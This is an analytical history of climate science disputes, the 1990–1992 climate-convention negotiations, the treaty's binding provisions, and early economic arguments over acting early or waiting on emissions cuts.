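In 1989 the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, published *Scientific Perspectives on the Greenhouse Problem*, by the eminent physicists Frederick Seitz, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg. Its argument soon reached the White House. None of the three was a climate specialist, but climate science had only recently become a field in its own right. It had grown out of a dozen or so largely separate disciplines, according to AIP's *Climate Science as a Profession* (2025). Nierenberg had also sat on the board that oversaw the Charney report.

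The greenhouse account did not fully explain the warming before 1940 and the pause that followed. Some scientists thought changes in the sun explained this better, and they expected the sun to weaken in the twenty-first century and offset much of the greenhouse warming. In 1991 two Danish scientists, Eigil Friis-Christensen and Knud Lassen, gave the idea more support in *Length of the Solar Cycle*, which showed that Northern Hemisphere land temperatures had closely followed the length of the sunspot cycle for over a century.

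The IPCC had already conceded that over a decade or so the sun could affect the climate about as much as greenhouse gases. But it argued that the sun's output goes up and down while the gases keep accumulating, so the gases would probably matter more in the long run.

A short calculation supports the reply. Satellite measurements had shown that the sun's output varies by about 0.1% over a sunspot cycle. The Earth absorbs 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so this variation amounts to 0.24 watts, a tenth of the greenhouse forcing since 1765. The sun would have to dim by about 1.7% and stay dim to cancel the 4 watts from doubled carbon dioxide. The Marshall physicists could answer that satellites had measured the sun's output for barely a decade, but they had no measurement of a change nearly that large.

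Later evidence went against the physicists on their main point. The sun's output has not risen since satellite measurements began in the late 1970s, while the world has warmed by most of a degree. The match between temperatures and the sunspot cycle also failed. In 2000, Peter Thejll and Lassen himself reported that temperatures had risen well above what the cycle implied. The physicists had a point about the warming before 1940, which was largely natural.

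#### Water vapour

Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised the strongest scientific objection. He was already involved in the field in 1979, when Charney's group thanked him for his comments. In its chapter *Processes and Modelling*, the IPCC expected water vapour to amplify the basic warming of 1.2 °C from doubled carbon dioxide. Lindzen argued in *Some Coolness Concerning Global Warming* (1990) that water vapour might reduce that warming instead.

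Lindzen's mechanism concerned tropical thunderclouds. Air rises in them, loses most of its water as rain, and then spreads out and sinks over the surrounding region. In a warmer world the clouds would reach higher, where the air is colder and can hold less vapour, so the sinking air would be drier. Even a little drying at that height would let considerably more heat escape to space. If he was right, doubling carbon dioxide would cause less than 1.2 °C of warming.

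He could also point out that models represented these clouds badly, and the IPCC itself called the models' treatment of convection crude. The satellite study by Raval and Ramanathan, the panel's main observational support, was only a partial answer because it compared warmer and cooler parts of the ocean, and a difference between two places may not show what happens when the whole planet warms.

A better test came in 1991, when David Rind and colleagues compared summer with winter in *Positive Water Vapour Feedback in Climate Models Confirmed by Satellite Data*. They found that the upper troposphere was moister in summer, when convection was stronger. Lindzen's mechanism implied that it should be drier. That June, Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines and cooled the world for about two years. Brian Soden and colleagues used the cooling to test water vapour feedback in *Global Cooling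 After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo* (2002). Satellites had recorded the air drying as it cooled, and a climate model reproduced the full cooling only when water vapour amplified it.

By 2021 the IPCC considered it virtually certain that climate sensitivity is above 1.5 °C. Lindzen was wrong about the direction of the feedback, but in 1990 he had found a gap in the evidence for a claim the panel called certain. Other scientists closed that gap, mostly after the panel published.

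#### Uncertainty

Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist, wrote in 1990 that the science contained some facts, much uncertainty and plain ignorance, and was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". He did not offer a rival theory. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote him beside similar statements about tobacco and AI, and argue that industries have often called for more evidence to delay regulation. That is a fair account of how companies used such arguments, but it does not show that Singer was wrong about the science in 1990.

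His description of the science was close to the IPCC's list of unknowns. He differed from the panel mainly over what to conclude from it. Whether an action is too drastic depends on how much it costs and how much harm waiting would do, and knowledge of the atmosphere does not settle that. On the science, the panel's answer was that the direction of change was certain even though the amount of warming was not, and that greenhouse gases would keep building up in the meantime.

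Singer's advice also depended on more observation helping soon. It did help with the cause of the warming, and the IPCC reached a first conclusion on that within five years. But the estimated range for climate sensitivity did not clearly narrow until 2021.

### Which steps rested on judgment

Scientists relied more on judgment the further they went from the gases themselves towards the harm that warming might do:

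| Step | Basis in 1990 | How far experts differed |
|---|---|---|
| From gas concentrations to forcing | Measurement and calculation | Little; the IPCC later cut its figure for carbon dioxide by 15% |
| From forcing to warming without feedbacks | Calculation | Hardly at all |
| Water vapour feedback | Calculation and some satellite data | A few dissented, Lindzen most prominently |
| Cloud feedback and the range for sensitivity | Conflicting models, then judgment | About threefold between the ends of the range |
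| Cause of the observed warming | Judgment | Hansen thought the evidence sufficient; the IPCC did not |
| Economic damage | Judgment | Twenty- to thirtyfold between disciplines in 1994 |

Governments could rely on calculation for the claim that more carbon dioxide would warm the world by a degree or so, but they needed expert judgment to believe that the warming might reach three or four degrees. The experts had the least evidence about how much the warming would cost, which is what a finance minister would most want to know.

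## What the negotiations and the treaty text show

In 1990 scientists knew least about how much damage warming would do, but governments spent most of the negotiations arguing about the cost of preventing it. They all had the same IPCC assessment. The large differences in their coastlines, coal reserves and oil revenues explain their positions better than any disagreement about the science.

The fullest insider account is *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, by Hecht and Tirpak, two officials of the American Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They took part in some of the events they describe and admit that they write from an American point of view. They also got some important details wrong, but readers can correct these using documents from the time.

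### From Toronto to the start of negotiations

The IPCC grew out of a disagreement in Washington about whether to negotiate a climate convention. After the Villach conference of 1985, Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, wrote to the American secretary of state to urge action. Most agencies that discussed the reply opposed a convention because they thought the evidence was incomplete and the likely measures were expensive. The Department of Energy also objected that the Villach report was not written by government officials. The EPA and the State Department favoured a convention.

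The agencies could agree on an assessment run by governments, and this proposal became the IPCC. Hecht and Tirpak, who attended the discussion, recall that some agencies supported it to "buy time". Others expected it to build agreement, as an earlier assessment had done for the ozone layer. The agencies that wanted delay thus helped create the panel whose report opened the way to treaty talks.

In June 1988 a conference hosted by Canada in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by a fixed date. This began the long argument over targets and timetables, meaning commitments to cut emissions by a set amount by a set date. The United States, which had at first refused to attend, distanced itself from the conference's conclusions.

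That summer's heat and drought raised public concern more than the temperature record justified. Stephanie Kinney worked on the negotiations at the State Department. In an interview with ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' recollections, she said that apart from the basic theory there were mostly three very hot summers, which campaigners, scientists and the media had turned into a crisis. She had little patience with environmental campaigners, but a few hot summers were indeed weak evidence of a change in climate.

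George Bush, then running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Early in 1989 his secretary of state, James Baker, told the IPCC's working group on policy responses that "time will not make the problem go away". Senator Claiborne Pell later summarised Baker's speech as four principles, in a debate printed in the U.S. Senate's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992):

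- Governments cannot afford to wait until they have resolved every uncertainty.
- Meanwhile they should take prudent steps that are already justified on other grounds.
- Measures should be as specific and cost-effective as possible.
- Solutions should reconcile economic growth with protection of the environment.

Baker was less bold than he sounded. The second principle describes a no-regrets policy, a measure worth taking for other reasons even if the feared harm never comes, so a government can follow it without believing anything about the climate. Baker gave no other speech on the subject because he withdrew from climate policy over a possible conflict of interest.

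Representatives of 68 countries attended the first ministerial meeting on global warming, held later in 1989 at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Hecht and Tirpak write that the ministers committed to stabilising carbon dioxide emissions by 2000, but also that the United States, supported by Japan and the Soviet Union, blocked a declaration with specific goals. Both can be true only if the ministers did not specify the level at which emissions should stabilise. That December, Bush told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that the United States would host the first round of treaty talks once the IPCC had reported.

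Governments were already bargaining when the IPCC met in Sundsvall, Sweden, in 1990 to adopt its overall report. The working group on science had approved its own summary in May, so the delegates fought mainly over recommendations and blame. India, speaking for the developing countries, wanted the text to hold industrial countries responsible. OPEC oil exporters wanted the word "safe" added to any mention of nuclear power or energy efficiency. The Soviet delegation pressed for Budyko's forecasts, which were based on past warm periods.

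Robert Reinstein, who became the chief American negotiator, told the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) that Saudi Arabia was openly protecting its oil and Australia its coal. At midnight on the last night there was still no report. Bert Bolin and about six others spent half an hour on the stage working out how to put one together, and the delegates finished at about 3:30 a.m.

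That autumn, ministers at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva called for negotiations. Many expected WMO and UNEP to run the talks, as they ran the IPCC. According to Boisson de Chazournes, developing countries rejected this because they thought the panel's scientific focus neglected their concerns about poverty and development. In December the General Assembly therefore created a negotiating committee under its own authority, open to every member state.

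### What each group of countries wanted

#### The European Community

The European Community wanted specific, binding targets for carbon dioxide. By June 1991, several industrial countries had set national targets. Germany had promised a cut of 25 to 30% from its 1987 level by 2005, Britain a return to its 1990 level by 2005, and Canada a return to 1990 levels by 2000 for all greenhouse gases except CFCs. France and Japan had set their targets per person.

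American officials gave unflattering explanations for European support for targets. Reinstein pointed out that Germany gained an emissions reduction of about 20% by taking over East Germany and closing its dirty power stations and factories. Britain gained a smaller one when its newly privatised power companies switched from coal to North Sea gas. He also believed that Europeans wanted to handicap American industry, which had cheaper energy. Hecht and Tirpak thought many European governments saw targets mainly as a way to show leadership by challenging the United States.

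Rivals' claims about motive are unreliable, but the point about energy is sound. Germany and Britain could promise cuts partly because they expected some of them to happen anyway. France had no such advantage, but it got most of its electricity from nuclear power and already had low emissions. European ministers may have been sincere about the climate, but their promise would cost less to keep than the one they wanted from Washington.

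They also had trouble carrying out the promise. The Community agreed in December 1991 to create a tax on carbon and energy, but its members had still not adopted one when Hecht and Tirpak wrote in 1994.

#### The small island states

Low-lying island states, which had the most to lose and almost no emissions to cut, negotiated together as the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). In *The 1991 Proposal on Elements for a Framework Convention on Climate Change*, submitted in June 1991, they called for immediate action based on the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage.

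The best-known sentence from the negotiations, "The proof, we fear, will kill us", came from this group. Gabbatiss (2023), in *The Carbon Brief Interview*, attributes it to Robert Van Lierop, the alliance's first chair. Van Lierop was an American civil rights lawyer whom Vanuatu had recruited as its ambassador to the United Nations. He had argued that islands could not wait for conclusive proof of global warming. When Gabbatiss quoted the sentence to him three decades later, he did not dispute it.

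Another island diplomat, St Lucia's ambassador, said on the opening day of the talks in February 1991 that the islands sided with those who believed climate change had already begun, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Eases Position on Global Warming*. This argument relied on a claim that the IPCC had said it could not yet support. Van Lierop's argument was stronger on the evidence of the time because it did not rely on that claim.

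In December 1991 the island states' alliance, AOSIS, set out its demands in two papers. *Creating the Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1991) proposed that developed countries hold carbon dioxide emissions at 1990 levels by 1995, five years before the date most Europeans had in mind, and then reduce them on an agreed timetable. *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991) proposed an insurance pool, funded by compulsory contributions from developed countries, to cover losses from the rising sea. The industrial countries rejected the idea. Article 4.8 of the finished convention mentions insurance in a list of actions that parties should consider.

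#### The developing countries and the oil exporters

The Group of 77 (G-77), the developing countries' bloc at the UN, argued that industrial countries had caused the problem and should solve it. Some members wanted no obligations at all. The group agreed that a treaty must not hold back its members' economic growth and that any help must be "new and additional" to existing aid.

They agreed on little else. Oil exporters feared losing revenue, while the islands were worried about rising seas. In December 1991 the islands had hoped to join a statement on commitments that Ghana would deliver for the whole group. The group's members could not agree on one, so Vanuatu spoke only for the islands.

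India proposed that developing countries receive matching financial support if they undertook to limit their emissions, and this proposal held the bloc together. Under Article 4.7, which adopts this idea, how well developing countries meet their commitments depends on whether developed countries deliver money and technology. The article also calls economic development and ending poverty the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries.

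The oil exporters also won recognition. Article 4.8 asks the parties to give full consideration to countries harmed by climate change or by measures against it. Its list of these countries starts with small islands and later includes economies that depend on income from fossil fuels.

### Doubt and cost in Washington

The United States wanted a framework like the 1985 Vienna Convention, which committed states in general terms to protect the ozone layer and left binding limits to the later Montreal Protocol. A State Department memorandum of August 1989 advised that "protecting the climate per se is not our objective" and that the aim was to protect social, environmental and economic well-being from the likely effects of climate change (National Security Archive, 2026). The United States insisted that any measures be voluntary, make sense for other reasons and cover all greenhouse gases together.

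Three officials shaped the Bush administration's climate policy: John Sununu, the chief of staff; Michael Boskin, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers; and Richard Darman, the budget director. William Reilly, the head of the EPA, briefed the Cabinet on climate change in 1989. He later recalled that Sununu dismissed the climate models as fundamentally flawed, while Boskin warned that a treaty would mean betting the economy.

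Sununu's doubts were genuine. He was an engineer, and according to Reinstein he tested new theories on a climate model on his own computer. When the EPA and the Department of Energy managed to agree on a speech for Bush to give at an IPCC meeting in early 1990, Sununu tore it up. Waldman and Hulac (2018) report in *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy* that he preferred scientists who rejected the emerging consensus, and that Washington think tanks such as the Cato Institute were promoting the same view. James Hansen told them that Sununu had misled the president.

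#### The cost estimates

Officials who feared the cost could point to alarming figures, and their opponents to reassuring ones:

| Source | Estimate for the United States |
|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers, 1990 | $800 billion to $3.6 trillion by 2100 to switch to less polluting energy |
| Congressional Budget Office | 1 to 2% of national output if the government phased in carbon taxes |
| Office of Technology Assessment, February 1991 | Carbon dioxide cuts of about 30% within 25 years at minimal cost |
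| National Academy of Sciences, 1991 | Greenhouse gas cuts of 10 to 40% at very low cost, some of them profitable |
| DRI/McGraw-Hill, for the Department of Commerce | $92 billion of output and over 560,000 jobs, from a tax holding carbon dioxide in 2000 at its 1988 level |

The largest total does not necessarily mean the highest yearly cost. Spread evenly over 110 years, $800 billion to $3.6 trillion comes to between $7 billion and $33 billion a year. If the council had discounted future costs to reach these totals, as economists usually do, the eventual yearly costs would be much higher. The consultants' $92 billion is about 1.5% of annual economic output, then a little under $6 trillion, so it falls within the Congressional Budget Office's range.

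The underlying disagreement was over method. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, and the National Academy of Sciences looked for equipment and practices that would save energy, and found many that would cost little. The economists asked how high a tax would have to be to make people use less fossil fuel, and how it would affect the rest of the economy. The first method can leave out the reasons people don't buy efficient equipment that would save them money, and the second can leave out cheap savings that a well-designed programme would capture.

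Hecht and Tirpak add that European governments had mostly used the first method and had run few models of the whole economy. These governments therefore expected savings where the US government expected losses, and better climate science could not have resolved that disagreement.

#### Which mattered more

White House officials gave both reasons for resisting targets, but the evidence suggests that fear of cost mattered more.

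The government's formal view of the science was close to the IPCC's. In 1992 the government told the other negotiators that scientists could not yet establish that human-caused warming had occurred, but that rising concentrations of greenhouse gases would probably raise temperatures. It also gave the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity. Other industrial countries accepted the same findings and still supported targets.

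The administration also kept its position when its own forecast improved. In April 1992 it estimated that existing measures would cut the country's net greenhouse gas emissions in 2000 by 125 to 200 million tonnes of carbon, or 7 to 11% of what it otherwise expected. That would leave them 1.4 to 6% above the 1990 level. Working backwards from these percentages gives the approximate totals:

- 1990 emissions: about 1,580 million tonnes
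- 2000 emissions without the measures: about 1,800 million tonnes
- the increase to prevent in order to return to the 1990 level: about 220 million tonnes
- the share of that increase the measures would prevent: between 57% (125 ÷ 220) and 91% (200 ÷ 220)

Environmentalists and other governments assumed that the United States could now accept a target, but the White House still refused. Its officials feared that rapid growth or low fuel prices might raise emissions and that a binding commitment would then force them to take expensive measures. Their concern was about legal liability under economic uncertainty and had little to do with climate models.

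In April 1993 the new president, Bill Clinton, committed the United States to returning its emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The IPCC did not find a discernible human influence on climate until two and a half years later, so new science on that point cannot explain the change in US policy.

Doubt about the science and concern about cost are not fully separable motives, however. Someone who thinks severe warming unlikely will accept only a small cost to prevent it. Hecht and Tirpak also link the two, writing that the senior officials were unconvinced that the evidence justified the expense. Doubt about the science made the officials less willing to pay, and the high cost estimates gave them a reason to dwell on that doubt.

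They also had an objection unrelated to climate science. The State Department estimated that by 2025 developing countries and the former communist states would produce two-thirds of the world's net carbon dioxide emissions, so limits on rich countries alone could achieve little in the long run. The Europeans answered that rich countries had to move first, and the convention adopted that principle in Article 3.1.

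### Six sessions and a British compromise

The committee met six times, counting the two halves of its fifth session separately. Boisson de Chazournes gives the dates from the UN's own reports:

| Meeting | Main developments |
|---|---|
| Washington, 4–14 February 1991 | The United States presents its climate strategy; delegates elect Jean Ripert of France as chairman |
| Geneva, 19–28 June 1991 | More European governments support commitments to cut emissions |
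| Nairobi, 9–20 September 1991 | Norway proposes a clearing house through which countries could trade emission reductions |
| Geneva, 9–20 December 1991 | Delegates combine the drafts of two working groups; the islands table their demands |
| New York, 18–28 February 1992 | The United States offers money to developing countries |
| New York, 30 April–9 May 1992 | Ripert presents a compromise on emissions, and the committee adopts the convention |

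At the first meeting, the United States announced that its greenhouse gas emissions in 2000 would be no higher than in 1987. The total included CFCs, which the country was already phasing out under the Montreal Protocol, so carbon dioxide emissions could rise while the total stayed level. The Europeans objected to this accounting, and the Americans eventually stopped counting CFCs.

Britain tried twice to bring the two sides together. In June 1991 its environment secretary, Michael Heseltine, proposed that Europe accept the American approach to counting gases, excluding CFCs, if the United States accepted targets phased in over time. The United States refused. That year Japan, supported by Britain and France, suggested that each country state what it would do and let others review its progress. Environmental groups called this "pledge and review" proposal "hedge and retreat", and the G-77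 rejected it.

The United States made its first concession, on money, in February 1992. It accepted for the first time that developing countries would need financial help to take part, and offered $75 million. Of this, $50 million would go to the Global Environment Facility, a fund linked to the World Bank, and $25 million would help countries measure their emissions and study their options. Bush would not say whether he would go to Rio until he had seen a satisfactory treaty. This gave his negotiators considerable leverage, because other governments did not want a climate treaty without the United States, then the largest emitter.

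The negotiators missed their first deadline and had to arrange an extra session in a hurry, according to *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* (Depledge, 2019). In April Heseltine's successor, Michael Howard, flew to Washington, and British negotiators drafted a paragraph at the State Department that referred to emissions in 2000 without requiring any particular level. Bush approved it and telephoned other leaders to ask for their support. Canada, Australia and France agreed, and many European governments followed reluctantly. Within days, delegates received the paragraph as the chairman's own draft.

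The committee's final session began on 30 April. The compromise was public by 4 May, when a reporter asked Ripert why his draft contained no targets and timetables. He answered that no government could guarantee its level of emissions. The committee adopted the text on Saturday 9 May, the date Bush gave in his message to the Senate, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1992). Hecht and Tirpak write that Ripert closed the talks on Saturday 11 April, which cannot be right because the final session had not yet begun.

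### How the text treats the science

In the preamble that the committee adopted, governments express concern that human activities "have been substantially increasing" greenhouse gas concentrations and that the stronger greenhouse effect "will" make the planet warmer on average. This closely follows what the IPCC had called certain in 1990. Governments are less definite about harm, writing that the warming "may adversely affect" ecosystems and people.

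In a later paragraph, the drafters acknowledged "many uncertainties in predictions of climate change", particularly in its timing, magnitude and regional patterns. Modellers had already admitted these weaknesses. So the drafters treated the direction of the change as settled, but not its size, speed or location.

The preamble omits the temperature record and contains no claim that the world has already warmed, let alone that people have warmed it. St Lucia's ambassador had wanted other countries to accept that climate change had begun. The text is based on gas measurements and physics, so a government could sign it while believing that all the warming of the past century was natural.

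The European Community proposed the objective in Article 2, which is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. The article does not define "dangerous", but it calls for stabilising concentrations soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, for food production to remain secure and for economic development to continue sustainably. Depledge argues that what counts as dangerous is ultimately a political question, and that scientists at the time could not have said what effects a given concentration would have.

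Bush's message to the Senate stressed that the objective concerned "concentrations (not emissions)". This wording was safer for him because it assigned no cut to any country. But actually meeting that objective would be far more demanding than limiting emissions. By the IPCC's figures, holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would have required cutting emissions immediately by more than 60%.

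Under the precautionary principle in Article 3.3, parties "should take precautionary measures" to anticipate, prevent or minimise the causes of climate change. If the damage could be serious or irreversible, governments should not treat scientific uncertainty "as a reason for postponing such measures". The same sentence also calls for policies to be cost-effective, "so as to ensure global benefits at the lowest possible cost".

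Under the article, a government may not refuse to act merely because the science is uncertain. It may still argue that a particular measure costs too much, which was the main American objection. The article also does not specify how much precaution is enough. The islands therefore got their principle but not the emission cuts they had wanted to base on it.

### What was binding

A treaty obligation usually uses the word "shall" and names something definite that a state must do. By that test, the convention imposed real duties to plan and report, and only vague ones to cut emissions:

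| Provision | Who it covers | What they must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3.3 | All parties | Let precaution guide them | Which measures to take, and how strict they should be |
| Article 4.1 | All parties | Publish inventories of emissions and run programmes to limit climate change | The content of the programmes |
| Article 4.2(a) | Developed countries and former communist states in Europe | Adopt policies that limit emissions | The amount and the deadline |
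| Article 4.2(b) | The same countries | Report on those policies and on expected emissions | Whether emissions actually return to 1990 levels |
| Article 4.3 | The richer developed countries | Provide new money, including the agreed full cost of developing countries' reports | The total amount |

The British paragraph became Article 4.2(a). Each country on the list "shall adopt national policies and take corresponding measures" to limit its emissions. The countries also recognise that a return "by the end of the present decade to earlier levels" would help change the long-term trend. This passage gives a date, 2000, but no specific level. The countries only recognise that the return would be useful, and the text includes allowances for different starting points, economic structures and the need for strong growth.

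Article 4.2(b) refers to 1990 emission levels but sets no deadline of its own for returning to them. Within six months of the convention's entry into force for it, each country must "communicate" detailed information on its policies and projected emissions, "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels". A country that reported on time but missed the 1990 level would have broken no definite obligation, provided that it had adopted some policies to limit emissions.

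On 8 May 1992, the day before the convention was adopted, Clayton Yeutter, who was coordinating the US administration's position, wrote to a senior congressman that the word "aim" in the text had been "carefully chosen" and was not a commitment, "binding or otherwise". Environmental groups read the text the same way, and complained at the final session that it did not even guarantee stable emissions.

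The treaty's aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels covers only the listed countries, although Hecht and Tirpak describe the immediate goal as returning global emissions to those levels. The preamble accepts that developing countries' share of world emissions "will grow to meet their social and development needs". Even if every listed country had met the aim, global emissions could have kept rising.

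Many of the countries that had wanted binding targets also struggled to meet weaker ones. By 1994 Japan expected its carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 to be 3.1% above the 1990 level, and Canada expected to miss its target. Ripert's remark that no government could guarantee its emissions was convenient for the US government, but it was also fair, since governments had little control over their emissions or were willing to use little.

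### Ratification and review

The vague wording made the treaty easy to ratify, because a senator could vote for it without accepting that warming was a serious danger. In the U.S. Senate debate of 7 October 1992, Republicans such as Mitch McConnell and Trent Lott supported it because it contained no targets, while Democrats such as Al Gore and George Mitchell supported it as a weak first step and blamed Bush for the weakness. McConnell said there was no conclusive evidence of significant long-term warming. He had obtained an assurance from the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee that any later commitment to targets would need the Senate's consent.

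The National Security Archive gives the Senate vote as 92 to 0, but the Congressional Record does not support that figure. According to the Record, the senators voted by division, standing to be counted, and at least two-thirds of those present were in favour. It contains no tally or names. Bush signed the instrument of ratification six days after the vote.

The review clauses were the one firm gain for those who wanted stronger commitments. Article 4.2(d) required the Conference of the Parties to examine at its first session whether the commitments in 4.2(a) and (b) were adequate, using the best available science and economics. It had to repeat the review by the end of 1998, and then regularly until the parties met the convention's objective. The clause did not oblige any country to accept deeper cuts, but governments that had avoided targets in 1992 would have to discuss them again within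 a few years, without anyone first having to win agreement to reopen the subject.

Boisson de Chazournes writes that governments already knew in 1992 that their commitments would not be enough. At the first conference, held in Berlin from 28 March to 7 April 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for developed countries, and these talks led to the Kyoto Protocol. Delegates in Madrid settled on the word "discernible" to describe the human influence on the climate more than seven months after the Berlin conference, so governments also began work on binding targets before the IPCC had found that influence.

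## The case for acting early and the case for waiting

Governments that favoured early action in 1992 needed reasons that did not depend on detecting human-caused warming. They appealed to precaution and insurance, and argued that some measures would pay for themselves anyway and that greenhouse gas concentrations would respond slowly to any cut in emissions. Governments that preferred to wait replied that cuts would be expensive, that scientists would soon know more and that better technology would make cuts cheaper. During the negotiations, economists were starting to quantify these arguments.

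### Reasons for acting before detection

The precautionary principle, which the parties accepted in Article 3.3, guards against treating uncertainty as a reason to expect little harm. The temperature record up to 1990 was consistent with a climate sensitivity anywhere from below 1 °C to above 4 °C, so a minister could not safely assume the low figure. But the principle does not specify how much to do. A minister could cite it to support a stricter building code or the closure of every coal mine. Closing the mines might itself do serious harm, particularly in a poor country with no other affordable fuel, and the principle provides no way to compare that harm with the harm from warming.

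The insurance analogy comes closer to indicating how much to spend. A household pays more for fire insurance than it expects to get back on average, because losing the house would hurt far more than the premium. A society might likewise pay more than its expected average loss to avoid a disaster. The comparison is imperfect because insurance only compensates people after a fire. Cutting emissions is more like installing sprinklers. Its value depends on how much damage it prevents, and a small cut prevents little.

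No-regrets measures avoid this difficulty because they are worth taking whatever happens to the climate. The National Academy of Sciences had found large savings of this kind in the United States, and sceptical economists asked why firms and households had not already made them. Cline, in *Modelling economically efficient abatement of greenhouse gases*, attributes the missed savings to poor information, distorted electricity prices and other market failures. He adds that a country can make these savings only once, after which its emissions start growing again from a lower level. No-regrets measures can therefore provide an initial cut but cannot hold emissions down for a century.

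The slow response of the atmosphere was the best physical argument against waiting, because carbon dioxide accumulates and nobody could remove it quickly. A rough calculation shows how much a decade mattered:

- In 1990 the concentration was 353 parts per million and rising by 1.8 a year, so ten years would add 18 parts per million.
- By the IPCC's 2001 formula, this adds 5.35 × ln(371 ÷ 353) = 0.27 watts per square metre of forcing.
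- If doubling carbon dioxide causes 3.7 watts of forcing and 3 °C of warming, the eventual warming is 0.27 × 3 ÷ 3.7, or about 0.2 °C.

Ten years of emissions committed the world to a noticeable amount of warming, but cutting those emissions by 10% would have prevented only about 0.02 °C. A modest early cut was worth making mainly if it led to larger ones, for example by changing which power stations companies built or by giving governments a treaty they could strengthen.

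### Reasons for waiting

The cost of cutting emissions depends heavily on speed, because power stations and buildings last for decades and replacing them early wastes money. In *To Slow or Not to Slow*, an early study of the costs and benefits of slowing warming, Nordhaus (1991) notes that his cost estimates are too low if governments cut emissions in a crash programme. This is a reason to cut gradually, but gradual cuts have to start sooner to reach the same concentration of greenhouse gases. Cost is a good reason for delay only if the cuts may turn out to be unnecessary or will become cheaper.

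Research might settle whether emission cuts were unnecessary, and on this point the case for waiting held up only partly. A government that waited for the IPCC's 1995 finding would have lost little time but also learned little about how large a cut to make, because the estimated range for climate sensitivity stayed wide until 2021.

The argument from technology turned out better than many environmentalists expected. In 2022 the IPCC reported that the unit cost of solar energy fell by 85% between 2010 and 2019. But solar panels became cheap partly because some governments subsidised them while they were expensive, which gave manufacturers a reason to build larger factories and improve the product. One country could have waited for others to subsidise them, but if every country had waited, the price would probably have fallen more slowly.

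### What the economists calculated

Nordhaus began by asking how much of the American economy depends on the weather. He estimated that highly sensitive activities such as farming and forestry produced about 3% of national output, moderately sensitive ones another 10%, and the rest of the economy 87%. The losses he could measure from 3 °C of warming came to about a quarter of 1% of national income. He raised this to 1% to allow for losses he had missed, an adjustment he called "purely ad hoc", and thought 2% was about the most that was likely.

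He then had to value damage that would come long after the emissions that caused it. The calculation depends on the gap between the interest rate and the rate of economic growth. A high interest rate makes future damage count for less today, but growth makes the damage larger because there is more to lose. If k is the gap between the two rates, Nordhaus's formula is

years of damage = 0.02 ÷ [(k + 0.005) × (k + 0.02)]

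The 0.005 reflects his assumption that added carbon dioxide stays in the air for 200 years on average, and the 0.02 a delay of 50 years before temperatures catch up. The result answers a hypothetical question. If people doubled the carbon dioxide in the air all at once and then let the excess disappear naturally, how many years' worth of full damage would that cost, in today's money? From this Nordhaus worked out the benefit of keeping one tonne of carbon out of the air, in 1989 dollars:

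| Interest rate minus growth rate | Years of damage | Benefit if damage is 0.25% of output | If 1% | If 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | $8.24 | $32.97 | $65.94 |
| 1% | 44 | $1.83 | $7.33 | $14.65 |
| 4% | 7 | $0.31 | $1.22 | $2.44 |

The highest benefit is more than 200 times the lowest. Differences in the damage estimates account for a factor of 8, and differences in the treatment of the future account for a factor of 27. By comparison, the top of the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity was three times the bottom.

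In his main case, Nordhaus valued the benefit of cutting a tonne of emissions at $7.33 and compared this with the cost. The first cuts cost almost nothing, but the cost of a further tonne rises to about $8 when emissions are 11% lower. He therefore considered an 11% cut efficient. It would cost about $3 billion a year worldwide and bring benefits worth about $6 billion. A 50% cut would cost $191 billion a year, around 1% of world output, for benefits of only $30 billion. His lowest estimate of the benefit justified almost no cuts, while his highest justified cutting emissions by about a third.

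Even the 11% overstates how much he was recommending on energy. About 9 percentage points would come from CFCs, which governments were already phasing out to protect the ozone layer, and carbon dioxide emissions would fall by only 2%.

Nordhaus was open about the weak foundations of his analysis and called the effects of warming on society "terra incognita". His most doubtful assumption was that the world in the mid-twenty-first century would have the same mix of industries as the United States in 1981. Many people in poor countries live by farming, and he acknowledged that some of these countries might suffer severely. He also left out uncertainty, aversion to risk and the chance of learning more, although the arguments for insurance and for waiting both depend on them.

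The economist Thomas Schelling discussed the position of poor countries in his 1992 presidential address to the American Economic Association, *Some Economics of Global Warming*. He expected warming to have little effect on the output of rich countries and thought poor countries were more vulnerable. But he suggested that their best defence might be economic development, since people with higher incomes depend less on the weather and can afford to protect themselves. On this view, money that rich countries spend on cutting emissions is a kind of foreign aid to the future inhabitants of poor ones, and should be weighed against other aid. This is a serious challenge to the case for early cuts, but it assumes that rich countries would otherwise spend the money on development, and development would do little for an island that the sea may cover.

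### The argument over discounting

In *An Optimal Transition Path for Controlling Greenhouse Gases*, Nordhaus (1992) introduced a fuller model called DICE, in which the economy and the climate affect each other over time. He compared five policies and concluded that a modest carbon tax would be efficient, while rigidly stabilising emissions or the climate would cost more than it was worth. The model's best policy cut emissions by about 10% from what they would otherwise have been, rising to 15% during the following century. *Pondering greenhouse policy*, a climate scientist's reply, called the model a "giant methodological step forward" because few economists had tried to weigh the cost of controls against the cost of doing nothing.

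Cline had reached the opposite conclusion in a book published the same year. He favoured cutting world emissions by a third and then holding them there. To find out why he and Nordhaus disagreed, he ran Nordhaus's model with different discount rates.

Economists usually discount future consumption for two reasons. People in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. Societies may also simply prefer to have benefits sooner, which economists call pure time preference. The standard formula adds the two:

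discount rate = pure time preference + (e × growth in income per person)

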